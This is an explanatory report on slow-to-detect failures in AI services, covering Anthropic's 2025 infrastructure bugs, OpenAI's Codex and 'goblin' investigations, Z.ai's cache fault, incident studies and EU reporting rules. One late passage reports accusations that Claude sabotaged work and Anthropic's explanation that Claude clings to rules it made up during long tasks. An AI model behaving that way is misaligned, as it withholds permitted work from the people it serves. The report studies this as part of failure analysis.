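| Token-selection bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's API | The likeliest next word could disappear | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

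In the last days of August, Sonnet 4 may have had all three bugs, while Haiku 3.5 had only one. Anthropic first observed the token-selection bug in Haiku 3.5 and never reproduced it on Sonnet 4. Grouping reports by model helps because a fault is easier to identify in a model that has no others, even if far fewer people are complaining about that model.

On 5 August, a routing bug began sending some ordinary, shorter Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of the model with a context window of one million tokens (the amount of text it can take in at once). The bug initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancing software, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

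The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock, roughly a ninetieth of the share in the worst hour overall. On Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, so a programmer using Sonnet 4 there could truthfully report that nothing was wrong.

Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. In the worst hour, if the router had chosen afresh for each message, 97% of 20-message conversations would have had at least one misrouted message (1 − 0.84²⁰), and a typical one would have had about three. With perfectly sticky routing, 16% of conversations would have gone entirely to the wrong servers and the rest would have been unaffected. Because of stickiness, an engineer who tries to reproduce the fault by sending hundreds of messages in one conversation is making little more than a single attempt. Opening a new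 conversation each time works better.

About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That figure counts a user with one stray message the same as a user with days of misrouted sessions. Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers answered short requests badly, or how much worse the answers were, so outsiders can't calculate how many bad answers the bug caused.

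On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers that corrupted some model output. An optimisation meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context, so a reply to an English question might contain a Thai greeting in the middle. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

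Anthropic removed this bug two days before it deployed the routing fix, although the routing error was 20 days older. The symptom probably helped, because a Thai word in an English sentence is obvious in a single example and points to the stage where the software picks tokens. A misrouted request only produced a worse answer.

### How the likeliest word went missing

The token-selection bug takes more explaining. For every position in its answer, a language model calculates a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

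pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and always takes the likeliest token. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Sampling from the whole vocabulary would occasionally produce nonsense, because the small probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up. Two filters prevent this. Top-k selection keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p selection keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draws a token.

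Suppose the support assistant is completing the sentence "To cancel the invoice, click …" and the model gives "Cancel" a probability of 0.70, "Void" 0.20, "Delete" 0.06, "Edit" 0.03, and everything else 0.01 in total. With a threshold of 0.99, top-p selection keeps the four named words. If a bug drops "Cancel", the sampler rescales the other three probabilities to sum to 1, and "Void" rises to 0.20 / 0.29, or 69%. The user gets a fluent sentence with the wrong instruction, even though the model gave the right word the highest probability.

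In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, the setting at which that token should always be chosen. Its engineers added a workaround for that case and put off dealing with the underlying cause.

The cause was a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision. Claude's software calculated the probabilities in bf16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, but the part of the TPU that does this arithmetic works natively in 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, may convert some operations to 32 bits to make them run faster, and the setting that permits this is on by default. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most likely were working with slightly different numbers.

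A simplified example shows how this can delete a token. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can store only multiples of 1/512, so a probability of 0.4105 is rounded to 210/512, or about 0.4102. Suppose one operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4105, and another keeps only the tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. The second operation drops the most likely token because its stored probability is 0.4102, although that token should always be kept.

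On 11 August 2025 Anthropic's engineers merged a small piece of code that reproduced the problem, and concluded that the compiler was behaving as designed. They then rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision mismatch and to treat tokens near the top-p threshold more accurately. They left out the December workaround because they believed they had removed the root cause. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the deployment date, and Anthropic's status page gives the 26th.

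But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. Claude is too large for one chip, so its probabilities are spread over tens of chips or more, and sorting them means moving data between chips. To save time, Anthropic used approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least probable ones it returns. Those mistakes should be harmless. On TPUs, however, a compiler bug made the operation return completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), so it could lose the most probable token. The December workaround had presumably been restoring that token regardless of why it was missing.

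This bug was very hard to reproduce. Batches change from moment to moment, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The result also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Rerunning a bad example on a quiet test machine and inspecting it closely could easily make the fault disappear.

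Anthropic rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It later noticed user reports about Opus 3 that matched the bug and rolled the change back for that model on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it had not reproduced the bug there. That was sensible because even after 1,000 failed attempts to reproduce a fault, it could still affect up to about 0.3% of requests. Anthropic also switched to exact top-k, after finding that it no longer slowed the model much, and moved more of the arithmetic to 32 bits.

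InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter who saw no sign of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions). The published test for the compiler bug only prints its output, so a person has to read it, and Anthropic's planned remedies were mainly more evaluations. The criticism seems right for this bug. The most probable token must survive every filter, and because that rule is exact, a program could check it on random numbers at many batch sizes without judging any answers. Anthropic did add tests for unexpected characters to its release process, but those would catch the output corruption and not a missing "Cancel".

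### Why the diagnosis was slow

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, spot-checked the results, and deployed to a small group first. None of this caught the bugs, and Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a benchmark has 500 tasks of one request each, and every misrouted request ruins its task, the original routing error would ruin roughly four tasks and lower the score by 0.8 points. That is less than the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of an unchanged agent. The error wouldn't affect an evaluation that doesn't go through the live router.

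Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and this also hid the damage. If a coding agent writes a line with a stray Thai character, the program fails, the agent reads the error and corrects the line, and the benchmark records a success, even though the user has waited longer and used more of their allowance. Counting steps per task would reveal this kind of loss, as it did with the defective harness that Sehgal and colleagues tested.

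Privacy rules also hindered the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the conversations people complained about. These limits protect users, and the company has promised better tools for investigating feedback without weakening them. A user who pressed the thumbs-down button or typed the /bug command in Claude Code gave the investigators much more information than one who complained on a forum. A company can also log facts about a request that reveal nothing personal, such as the server pool, the model version and the number of tokens. For the routing error, the length of the request and the name of the pool would have been enough to trace the cause.

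Negative reports spiked on 29 August, the day of a load-balancing change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. The link looks obvious in hindsight, but the engineers had a reason to miss it. Anthropic holds all its platforms to strict standards of equivalence, and if every server gives equally good answers, moving requests between servers can't affect quality. The change also contained no mistake that a reviewer could have found by reading it. It exposed more traffic to a fault that was already 24 days old, so a team looking only for new bugs would have cleared it.

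Users who suspected that Claude got worse at certain hours may have been right about the pattern. The share of misrouted requests varied from hour to hour, and the token-selection bug could have come and gone with traffic, since batch sizes generally depend on how busy the servers are. Anthropic says that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and that infrastructure bugs alone caused the problems. That is compatible with an hourly pattern, because server load can change a bug's effects without anyone intending it.

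Anthropic also announced the repair slightly early. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, listed the routing error as resolved after a fix on 4 September. According to the postmortem, the fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or Bedrock until 18 September. The notice named two bugs but left out the output corruption, though it said Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1, one of the models the corruption had affected. Three days later Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. Anyone confirming a fix from outside therefore has to keep testing after the deployment date on a status page, and to test on the platform they use.

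Anthropic's remedies included plans to develop evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software and to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. When complaints about Claude Code arrived in 2026, Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the servers running the models were unaffected, which narrowed the search to the surrounding software. It doesn't say whether the new evaluations made that quick confirmation possible.

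### Codex and the missing main cause

OpenAI investigated under harder conditions, because the team had complaints but no confirmed fault. Public reports that Codex had become worse increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's own usage and its main product metrics did not immediately show a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's report, describes how a group of engineers spent a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes.

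Their first move was to improve the examples. A new version of the /feedback command let users classify a problem and describe it, and let engineers trace a conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. The team was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. All OpenAI employees switched to the same setup as outside customers. The engineers also removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off for some users, and began removing 80 more, to reduce the number of places where a fault could hide. Then they went through the system:

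| What the team examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| Each type of hardware | Slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI removed |
| Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary | Quality falls with each summary, and more sessions were using it |
| The tool that edits files | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again |
| Time limits | The model retried slow tasks with ever longer limits |
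| Constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens the model may choose | A bug that made answers switch language in mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions |
| More than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model | Two extra line breaks in each request, with no effect on performance |
| Versions of the command-line tool from 0.40 onwards | No decline |
| Web search, and two months of prompt changes | No decline |
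| Errors in setting the working directory | No change in frequency |
| Delays across the system | Up to 50 milliseconds extra on some requests |

The team blamed a steady decline on a combination of small faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, and Tibo concluded that no single large fault explained it. New features such as compaction had encouraged some of these shifts. People were also attaching more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI's evaluations favoured simple setups and short conversations.

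To test whether hardware was affecting quality, OpenAI trained statistical models to predict, hour by hour, whether users kept using Codex. The inputs were the model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. Retention is a rough measure of satisfaction, but it covers people who leave without complaining. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to quality, for example if the older machines mostly served a region where it was late evening. OpenAI therefore also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, and the two methods agreed.

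Tibo gives no figures for how much each fault lowered quality, except for the language bug, so a reader can't tell whether the faults together explain the complaints. Rising expectations could explain some of them. Tibo doesn't report whether complaints later fell. If they did, the fall couldn't be credited to any one repair, because the team changed many things in the same week, which makes sense when customers are unhappy.

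The search missed one substantial fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the outside developer johnzfitch, describes a security measure that OpenAI shipped on 1 October 2025 in version 0.43.0 of the command-line tool. Before the main program started, the measure deleted certain environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit from the computer they run on. The deleted variables tell programs where to find shared libraries. For users with unusual installations, often scientists or people working with GPUs, the programs that Codex launched could no longer find their fast mathematical libraries and fell back to slow ones without an error. A matrix calculation that should have taken 0.239 seconds took 2.71, about 11 times as long.

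Users saw the setting intact in their terminal, but it was empty inside Codex. The deletion happened before most of the logging started, so the logs didn't record it. In January 2026 johnzfitch connected the change to a cluster of reports about disappearing settings, wrote a minimal test that printed the variables from inside Codex, and filed the result as a bug report on 8 January. OpenAI merged a fix the next day and thanked johnzfitch in the release notes.

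OpenAI's test of successive versions started at 0.40, so it covered versions from before and after the fault. It found no decline, probably because the test machines didn't depend on the deleted settings. The employees who moved to the public version would also have missed the fault unless their computers depended on those settings. Reproducing a user's problem may therefore require that user's environment as well as the public product. The fault may have contributed to the slow tasks and long time limits that the team attributed to the model's persistence, since a calculation that takes 11 times as long is likely to exceed its limit. But it can't explain the original complaints, which began around the middle of September, two weeks before the faulty version came out.

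### Investigations in 2026

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, also known as Zhipu AI, published an investigation of a fault that appeared only under heavy load. Programmers who used GLM-5 in coding agents had complained of garbled text, repetition and strange characters. According to the news summary *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, the engineers couldn't reproduce these problems in their standard test environment, which suggested that the model itself was sound. They then imitated the live service, in which one group of machines reads prompts and another writes answers. The fault appeared when they changed the ratio between the groups and raised the load.

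While a model works on a request, it stores intermediate results for the text so far in memory called the KV cache. When a request ended early, the answering machines could give its memory to a new request while the prompt-reading machines were still writing the old request's data there, which corrupted the new request's cache. Z.ai fixed this by making the answering machines wait for confirmation that the writing has stopped before they reuse the memory. The engineers also found and fixed a second timing error, in which the software used cached data before it had finished loading.

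During the investigation, Z.ai also found a warning signal in speculative decoding, which GLM-5 uses to save time. A fast method guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. It accepted very few guesses when the text was garbled and unusually many when the text was repetitive. Z.ai now aborts an answer if the average run of accepted guesses is below 1.4 tokens once the answer is longer than 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate is above 0.96. Engineers normally collect these figures to measure speed, but Z.ai can also use them to detect bad text while the answer is still being written, without a judge.

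Beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. This is a mild example of a component misbehaving, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents the tracing unusually well. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The breakthrough came after the release of GPT-5.4, when OpenAI grouped traffic by personality. Responses to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions. That is 27 times their share of traffic, and Nerdy responses contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

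The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of this. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, the habit grew almost as fast, in relative terms, without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI attributes the spread to a loop in which the model's own outputs became training examples for later rounds.

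Confirming the repair was harder. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4, as expected from the diagnosis. But GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data for future models. In Codex, it instructed GPT-5.5 not to talk about goblins. Like Anthropic's December 2024 patch, that instruction suppresses a symptom without fixing its cause, so removing it would bring the goblins back. Anyone can test this with a command OpenAI published that removes the instruction.

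Other complaints are easier to trace. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its staff spent 24 hours reading feedback, analysing usage and talking to users. They identified four problem areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. The most expensive settings were too easy to select, a redesigned desktop app hid familiar features, some multi-agent workflows had become worse, and plugin submissions and other areas had bugs. Users could see most of these problems on the screen. Only the decline in multi-agent workflows resembles a silent partial failure, and finding its cause would require the slower procedure.

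The search for a cause behind the November 2026 accusations of sabotage against Claude is still at an early stage. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude clings to rules it made up during a long task, and said this also happens in Anthropic's own work. RBC-Ukraine reports that he also confirmed that Anthropic had deliberately limited some abilities of Claude Fable 5.2 that could greatly speed up AI development. An AI researcher who gets poor help from Claude could therefore be meeting either the limits or the excessive caution. Grouping the complaints by type of task would help to separate the two, since the deliberate limits should mostly affect AI research, while the self-made rules should cause trouble in any long task.

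## Dating the failure and writing the postmortem

Engineers usually write a postmortem after they confirm a repair. Its readers want to know how long the fault lasted, and the answer depends on which dates the writer uses for the start and end.

Suppose one copy of the support assistant's help-page index stops updating on 10 February. This does no harm until 3 March, when the company moves the "cancel" button. A user first complains on 5 March. The company opens an investigation on 16 March, repairs the copy on 20 March and publishes its postmortem on 27 March. The copy was out of date for 38 days, but users got wrong directions for only 17. Counting from 3 March, a user noticed the problem after 2 days and the company after 13. The 45 days from the broken update to the postmortem include the time the company took to detect the failure, repair it and write the postmortem.

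### Five dates for the Claude faults

Anthropic's postmortems of 2025 and 2026 supply most of these dates for six faults:

| Fault | Start | First complaint | Investigation | Fix | Postmortem | Days from start to fix / to postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, 2025 | 5 August | Early August | Late August | 4 September | 17 September | 30 / 43 |
| Output corruption, 2025 | 25 August | No separate date | Late August | 2 September | 17 September | 8 / 23 |
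| Token-selection bug, 2025 | 25 or 26 August | No separate date | Late August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 17 September | 9 to 18 / 22 or 23 |
| Lower default effort, 2026 | 4 March | Soon after | Early March | 7 April | 23 April | 34 / 50 |
| Caching bug, 2026 | 26 March | No separate date | Already under way | 10 April | 23 April | 15 / 28 |
| Length limit, 2026 | 16 April | No separate date | Already under way | 20 April | 23 April | 4 / 7 |

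Patil's claim that the erosion has gone on for weeks by the time of a postmortem fits five of the six faults. But Anthropic didn't discover any of them through the postmortems. Users had complained, engineers had found the causes, and Anthropic had deployed its fixes between 3 and 16 days before it published. The main exception is the routing fix, which finished reaching Amazon's Bedrock service on 18 September 2025, a day after the date on Anthropic's first postmortem.

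The table also shows two kinds of delay. In 2025, Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation. In 2026, it began looking into complaints almost as soon as the first change went out, but didn't reverse that change until 7 April. It had made the change deliberately and had to be persuaded that users disliked the result. An investigation can be open for weeks before the investigators accept that anything is wrong, so "time to detect" needs a definition. Anthropic says that the caching bug took over a week to trace, for example, but doesn't say whether it counted from the release or from the first report.

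The first complaint is the least reliable way to date the failure. The routing error began on 5 August and at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, so some of the complaints from "early August" were probably about ordinary bad answers, and some may have come before the error. In 2026, Vanik's logs showed a decline in February, before any change that Anthropic has named.

Accounts of the 2026 episode disagree about how long it lasted for the same reason. Anthropic wrote that it had been looking into reports "over the past month", InfoQ counted six weeks of complaints, and Willison wrote of two months. The first change and the last fix were 47 days apart, which is closest to InfoQ's figure. Two months would put the start in February, before the first change.

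### Wu's 22 silent incidents

Wu's study of a personal-assistant agent has more detail about the silent period than Anthropic's postmortems do. The agent runs about 40 scheduled jobs and uses eight model providers. One person operates it, with Claude as a programming assistant. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu collected every incident that met three conditions: it reached the live system, every automated indicator stayed healthy for some period while the system was failing, and it ended with a full postmortem. Twenty-two incidents qualified, and Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice:

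| How the error escaped | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaved unexpectedly | 1 | Invalid text stopped a monitoring script, which stayed dead for 7 days |
| The code assumed something untrue | 4 | A function looked for a file in three wrong places |
| A layer of software swallowed or blurred the error | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
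| The system turned the error into false content | 4 | The invented Hugging Face crisis |
| Somebody skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool was blind | 8 | A finished, tested daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

Wu found that failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and that the duration had little to do with how complicated the code was. Tests soon caught bugs in the code, but faults in schedules, file locations or the monitoring programs lasted longer because no tests covered them.

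Both ends of that range are less certain than they look. Wu also describes a nine-hour outage, shorter than the stated minimum, in which three separate alarms failed. The 60-day case was a backup that the operating system was blocking. Wu calls those 60 days the longest silence in the collection, but elsewhere calls them an investigation and describes testing and rejecting six explanations over several weeks. For much of that time the operator knew the backup was failing but didn't know why. Wu says detection takes ten to a hundred times as long as repair in failures like these, but this case seems to be a counterexample.

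Wu estimates that a person noticed about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output. This figure is an impression rather than an exact count, because it comes from a table of what Wu calls "qualitative shares". Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, with no programming allowed, and says this still catches more than the automated checks.

Wu audited the first 15 incidents and found that the earlier checks would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards had a success rate of 87%. Wu concludes that such audits prevent old failures from returning but can't predict new ones.

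The zero is almost guaranteed, because an incident that the existing checks had caught would have had no silent period and so would not have entered the collection. The 87% is more informative, but it is the share of incidents for which Wu, who helped write the new checks, judged them adequate. It doesn't measure how many later faults the checks stopped.

Wu acknowledges other limits. The study covers one system on one computer, and its operator may be unusually attentive. No independent reviewer classified the incidents, and Wu thinks a reasonable reader might exclude two or three of them. Claude helped to build the system, co-wrote the postmortems and drafted the paper, though Wu has published the records so that others can check the figures. The study is good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have failures that a reader of its output spots, but only weak evidence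 of how often this happens elsewhere.

### Evaluation blindness

Bajaj's term for this condition is evaluation blindness. A team has a set of measurements M₁ … Mₙ, each with a range of values that is normal for a healthy system. For a system in state s, Bajaj defines

δ(s) = 1 if at least one Mᵢ(s) lies outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise.

The team is blind if the system is failing and δ(s) is 0. Bajaj then asks whether any measurement that the team's existing signals allow would reveal the fault. If one would, the blindness is incidental, and the team only has to add that measurement. If none would, the blindness is structural, and the team needs a new source of information, such as human judgement.

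The out-of-date index is an incidental case, because a dated test page in every copy would expose it. The blindness is structural if the company's help pages misstate a tax rule. The assistant repeats the mistake, and no comparison with the help pages can show that the answer is wrong, so the company needs to ask a tax expert.

Structural blindness can be hard to distinguish from incidental blindness. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. TRL used one average for a whole sequence of text where it needed a separate ratio for each token. The training curves looked normal, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also writes that an audit of the individual ratios would have detected it. The training program already had those ratios, so the blindness looks incidental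 by Bajaj's own definition.

Bajaj counts 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people learned of the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The main figures exclude another 14 incidents, which are composites built from anonymised company experience.

The selection favours silent failures, since an outage that triggers an alarm and is fixed in ten minutes rarely leads to a lawsuit. Some of the cases also fit the subject poorly. In the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, faulty accounting software introduced in 1999 led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people. That was a grave failure of measurement, but Horizon wasn't an AI system in any usual sense. In another case, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, but the lawyer's office had no monitoring system that could have missed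 the error.

The labels have problems too. All five incidents in the "evaluation failures" class are silent by definition, and without them the silent share falls from 53% to 45% (14 of 31). Bajaj defines a silent failure as one that people discover weeks to months later, but gives the median detection time across all 36 incidents as 72 hours. If 19 of the 36 had taken weeks to discover, the median would be weeks. A second person labelled 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but only on the type of failure, not on whether it was silent. The reference list also attaches the identifier of Wu's paper to a different title and authors. The distinction between incidental and structural blindness is still useful without the 53% figure.

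### What monitors catch in commercial services

Microsoft's records are far larger and don't depend on lawsuits. Chen and colleagues, who found that people report a much larger share of incidents in generative-AI services than in others, also compared the reliability of reports from people and monitors. In the generative-AI services, 6.6% of people's reports were false alarms, against 11.0% of the monitors'. In the other services, people did slightly worse than monitors, at 4.8% against 3.8%. So a report about an AI service was more likely to be genuine if it came from an engineer or customer than from a monitor, but it was also more likely to go to the wrong team first. Monitors sent 90.7% of their incidents to the right team at the first attempt, because the ticket names the service that failed. Of the generative-AI incidents that people reported, 14.3% had to change teams.

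The generative-AI incidents also took longer to resolve, averaging 1.12 units of time against 0.65 for the others. (Microsoft doesn't disclose the length of a unit.) Slow detection can't fully explain the gap, which remained when Chen and colleagues compared only incidents that monitors had found.

A later study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Kai Wu, 2025), appears to point the other way. It examined 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft platform that runs language, image and speech models. Between April and June 2025, automatic alerts caught 115 of the 156, or 74%, before any customer reported them.

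But almost all of these failures were loud. Ranganathan and colleagues list the HTTP status code for each incident: 115 with code 500, 16 with 408, 14 with 503, and a few others. The counts add up to 156, so every incident produced an error that a machine could count. Only about 5 of the 156 came from invalid output caused by a wrong setting. No fault like the out-of-date index, which returns code 200 every time, appears in the list. It may be more surprising that automatic alerts didn't catch the remaining 26% first, even though these were severe failures with explicit error codes.

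Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from what each one admitted:

| Study | Incidents | Which incidents qualified | Share not found first by a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 22 | Those in which every check stayed healthy | All, by selection |
| Bajaj | 36 | Public cases, many from courts, regulators and the press | At least 53% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hundreds of thousands | Generative-AI incidents at Microsoft, 2020 to 2024 | 38.3% |
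| Chen and colleagues | An equal number | Incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services | 13.7% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 | Severe incidents on one Microsoft platform, all with error codes | 26% |

The rows include only failures that someone found. Pandey and Singh believe that undetected failures aren't rare, which is plausible, but these records can't show how many there are.

### Facebook's ranking fault

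These problems are older than chatbots. Facebook's News Feed ranks posts with machine-learning systems and uses "downranking" to show doubtful posts to fewer people without deleting them. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation. According to an internal document described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), the feed was distributing posts from repeat offenders instead of suppressing them, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. Probable nudity, violence and Russian state media also escaped downranking. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the ranking fault on 11 March 2022.

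This fault has two possible start dates because, according to the document, the bug entered the system in 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Press reports gave the duration as six months, but October to 11 March is at most 161 days, a little over five months. Six months is closer to the time from the first surge to The Verge's article of 31 March.

The internal report called the episode a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company Meta, confirmed the bug but said The Verge had "vastly overstated" it (Arab News, *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook*). He said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which matched small, temporary rises in its internal metrics. He also said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect.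 Fortune (2022) reported him as saying that only a very small number of posts are eligible for promotion or downranking, and complained that he gave no data.

Both descriptions could be accurate. The Verge later clarified that the 30% applied to accounts that Facebook had marked as repeat offenders. If those accounts normally received 1% of all views, a 30% rise would take them to 1.3%, a large increase for the accounts but a small change to the feed. A view "exposed" to a risk also isn't necessarily a view of a harmful post. Facebook didn't publish how many extra views the posts received, which would have settled the matter.

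It is uncertain whether the fault was silent in the strict sense, because the accounts don't say whether an alert or a person first detected the surge. The company's own figures did change, and most of the delay came from tracing the cause. The fault was silent for everyone outside the company, because users couldn't see which posts Facebook had meant to hide. They learned of it only when someone passed the internal report to a journalist.

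### What to record

Wu recommends that every incident report state how long the failure was silent and who noticed it, as an addition to the framework that Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They ask for facts about the system, such as the version of every tool an agent could use and whether the tool needed a login, with links to archived copies of the instructions as they stood at the time. They also want developers to keep detailed records of what the agent did with each tool. Those records help an engineer reproduce the failure, while Wu's additions help a manager decide which monitor to build.

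Some of the facts will be uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) contains a proposal, written for reports to authorities, that suits internal postmortems as well: the reporter marks each entry as known, estimated or unknown, and sends an initial report that later ones can correct. For the support assistant's index fault, the main entries might be:

| Entry | Content | Status |
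|---|---|---|
| Copy stopped updating | 10 February | Known, from the copy's log |
| Users began to get wrong directions | 3 March | Known, from the release record |
| First user noticed | 5 March or earlier | Estimated, from the first complaint |
| Company noticed | 16 March | Known |
| Who noticed | A support agent who read three similar complaints | Known |
| Copy repaired | 20 March | Known |
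| Extra bad answers | About 21,800 (17 days × 1,280) | Estimated |
| Users who gave up on the assistant | No figure | Unknown |

The last entry is worth keeping even though it is empty, because without it a reader might assume the complaints account for all the lost trust.

Wu also divides the cause into three parts. The trigger starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing. In the invented Hugging Face crisis, the trigger was one invalid character and the amplifier was the logging function that mixed error messages with results. The concealers Wu found in other incidents included a status file that always recorded success and a diagnostic tool that returned nothing when the operating system blocked it.

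Suppose one of the index's 25 copies stopped updating because a password expired. The expired password is the trigger. The amplifier is the assistant's failure to check whether a newer version of a page exists before answering from it. The concealer is the update program's practice of recording success for the whole index when only 24 copies succeed. If the company only renews the password, a full disk could cause the same failure next month. Recording each copy's result separately would expose both faults, and any other that stops the updates.

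Wu records a failure of this kind, in which a program lacked a line of code it needed. Wu fixed it in one place, and two days later an automatic tool inserted the same mistake into eight other programs. Wu turns each lesson into a written rule, and then into a scanner that checks all the code for violations. When Wu counted, no failure had returned where a scanner existed, but the oldest scanner had been in use for a few months at most.

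A postmortem that names a single root cause can leave out other causes that contributed. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues classified it by the one that came first in the incident summary. That rule is workable for counting 156 incidents, but in an individual postmortem it would tend to favour the trigger, since people usually tell a story from its beginning.

Wu's protocol requires finding the full chain of causes before any repair. That may suit a personal assistant with one user, but a commercial service should normally stop the harm first, as Microsoft's engineers did. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of all the incidents by changing code. They relied more on rollbacks, new settings and improvised measures. A postmortem should therefore give separate dates for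 when the harm ended and when the cause was removed. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround stopped a symptom at once, but the deeper compiler bug behind it surfaced eight months later.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties after release on providers of high-risk AI systems and of the largest general-purpose models. High-risk systems include tools for recruitment, credit decisions and education, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national authorities.

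The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives the reporting deadlines as 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. These periods run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so they don't begin while a failure goes unnoticed.

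In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its provider significantly changes the design afterwards.

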